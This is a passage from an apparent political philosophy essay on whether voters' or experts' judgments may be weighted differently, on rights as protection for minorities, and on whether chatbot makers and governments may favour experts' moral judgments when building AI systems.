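Lower weights do not reliably protect minorities either. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters want to close a religious minority's places of worship, and that an official halves the weight of their votes because they are prejudiced. The proposal fails by 30 votes to 40. If 70 voters want it, it passes by 35 votes to 30. Halving the votes works only while fewer than two-thirds of the voters are hostile, so it fails when the minority most needs protection. Giving the 70 no votes would stop the proposal, but the other 30 would then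 decide everything else too, including taxes.

A fixed right to worship protects the minority in both cases, provided the courts enforce it, while leaving everyone an equal vote on other matters. It also binds prejudiced people whom no test would have identified. The right answers Brennan's complaint about incompetent power as well, because it limits the damage careless voters can do, and nobody has to identify them first.

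Someone still has to write and interpret the rights. Waldron objects that people disagree about rights as much as about other questions of justice, and that letting judges settle these disagreements gives a few people the final decision. Fixed rules can also be unjust, as when the United States Constitution of 1787 required the return of people who had escaped from slavery. Rights therefore work best when they are few and forbid only serious wrongs, leaving most questions to voters.

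The choice is easier for a survey, because removing prejudiced respondents would misstate what the population thinks. The researchers can publish the full result, and whoever uses it can decline to act on a preference that would violate someone's rights.

### Law, advice and AI systems

Estlund's requirement applies to the use of force, by which he means only violence and imprisonment, including the threat of either for not paying a fine. His objection to expert votes is therefore strongest when the result will be law, because a citizen who thinks the experts are wrong about assisted dying, for example, cannot opt out of the criminal code.

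Advice is different because people can ignore it. A hospital's ethics committee may give its most experienced member's view more weight when it advises a family, just as a patient may follow one doctor over three others. The family is free to disagree, so no one has gained authority over it. The demographic objection still applies, however, because it concerns accuracy, not authority. Members who all trained in the same place may share a bias that their experience does not correct. The committee should therefore explain its reasons and report any dissent, so the family can judge the advice for itself.

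A company that trains a chatbot on moral judgments is in a similar position if people can easily switch to another. It could give nurses more weight on whether a reply contains sound medical information, which researchers can check. It could also give ethicists more weight on moral questions, if it told users whose judgments it had favoured. That would probably not wrong anyone who chose the chatbot, but the company would still need evidence that the ethicists' judgments were better.

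People sometimes have less freedom to decline a system than they appear to. A job applicant does not choose the system that an employer uses to screen her, and switching chatbots achieves little if every company relies on the same panel of experts. If a government used such a system to decide who receives disability benefits, the people it turned down would have no alternative. The original chatbot's users may have accepted its experts, but that would not justify using the system on these claimants. The government would owe them the same kind of justification that it owes them for a law.
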